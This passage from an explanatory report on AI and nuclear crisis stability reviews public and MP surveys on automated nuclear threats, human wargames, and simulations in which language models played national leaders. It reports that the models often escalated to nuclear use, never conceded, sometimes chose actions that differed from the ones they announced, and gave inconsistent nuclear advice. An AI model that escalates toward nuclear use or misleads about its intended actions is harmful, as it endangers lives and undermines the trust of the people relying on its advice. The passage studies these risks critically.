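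Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against Russian forces there, but had not explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some respondents were told that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

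In the first study, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation raised respondents' estimate of the chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points, and their estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear use by 13 points. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent without it.

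A second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to back down.

In October 2024, 117 MPs read all three versions.

| Average response from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI decides |
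|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use, but it reduced support for crossing Putin's line by about 9 percentage points, or roughly ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. They write in their 2026 article that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but among MPs only the greater willingness to back down has clear support.

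MPs are much closer to real decision-makers than most survey respondents. But they answered alone, without advisers, allies or intelligence briefings, and the scenario told them that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real government would have to wonder whether the system existed and was switched on. If it had much better AI than its opponent, it might also think it could disable the system or deceive its sensors. The experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that some politicians would be more cautious if they were sure that a machine controlled the weapons.

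In the public studies, explicit nuclear threats also increased support for British military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A state that makes such threats might therefore win one crisis but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### Crisis games with people

Wargames let researchers watch people respond to each other over several moves. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of how much Purple State used AI, and the other had to guess. Purple State followed a script in which it kept escalating.

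In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of response. Players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities emphasised diplomacy more in their discussions. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only after conventional fighting has begun.

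CSIS takes the first-round result as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. But with about 15 players in each group, the games could reliably detect only a very large difference in how often players chose a given kind of response, perhaps 45 percentage points. Both states in the scenario also had a second-strike capability, so the first round did not test how people would react if they thought AI was about to take theirs away.

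The 580-player wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* came closer to that situation, because some groups had secret access to the other side's nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this access launched a nuclear attack. If real leaders did so at even the lower rate, the chance of at least one nuclear attack over four such crises would be 37 per cent.

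*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a journalist who took part, describes a more recent game about Taiwan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. American congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders and had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could defend their ships and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group required a person to approve each shot and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse. The script then had the system malfunction and kill American personnel anyway.

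The players' choice is some evidence that people are reluctant to give up control, but the malfunction is no evidence of how often real systems would fail. The game also shows how Americans expect Chinese generals to act, and real Chinese generals may act quite differently.

Wargame players know that nobody will die, which may make them more reckless than a real leader. They also can't lose their country, which may make them less desperate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command during a real crisis. Wargames are better for finding mistakes and pressures that planners had overlooked than for estimating how often leaders would go to war.

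### Crisis games with language models

Language models can play many more war games than people can, but their choices are evidence about real leaders only to the extent that the models reason like those leaders. Two studies tested models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models escalated unpredictably in simulated conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

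Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional superpowers. Each turn, it assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating further, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

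At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent involved threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred three times. Payne says that Gemini chose one of these and that the other two were accidental escalations of less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. But in some footnotes he describes GPT-5.2 as choosing full-scale war. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

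GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without a fixed deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and became far more likely to use nuclear weapons. This resembles the worry that a brief AI lead could make a government feel it had to act before its chance disappeared. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

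The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne's instructions described one leader as having a dangerously high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to use nuclear weapons. Language models can reason their way to nuclear use under these rules, but the results are weak evidence that a president would do the same. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

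Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for advice instead of having them compete. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

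Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. The difference could be bias or a reasonable response to different military doctrines. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so the results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Brinkmanship can depend on telling a 2 per cent risk of war from a 9 per cent one, but a leader who relied on such a model in a crisis might get different advice just by asking again.
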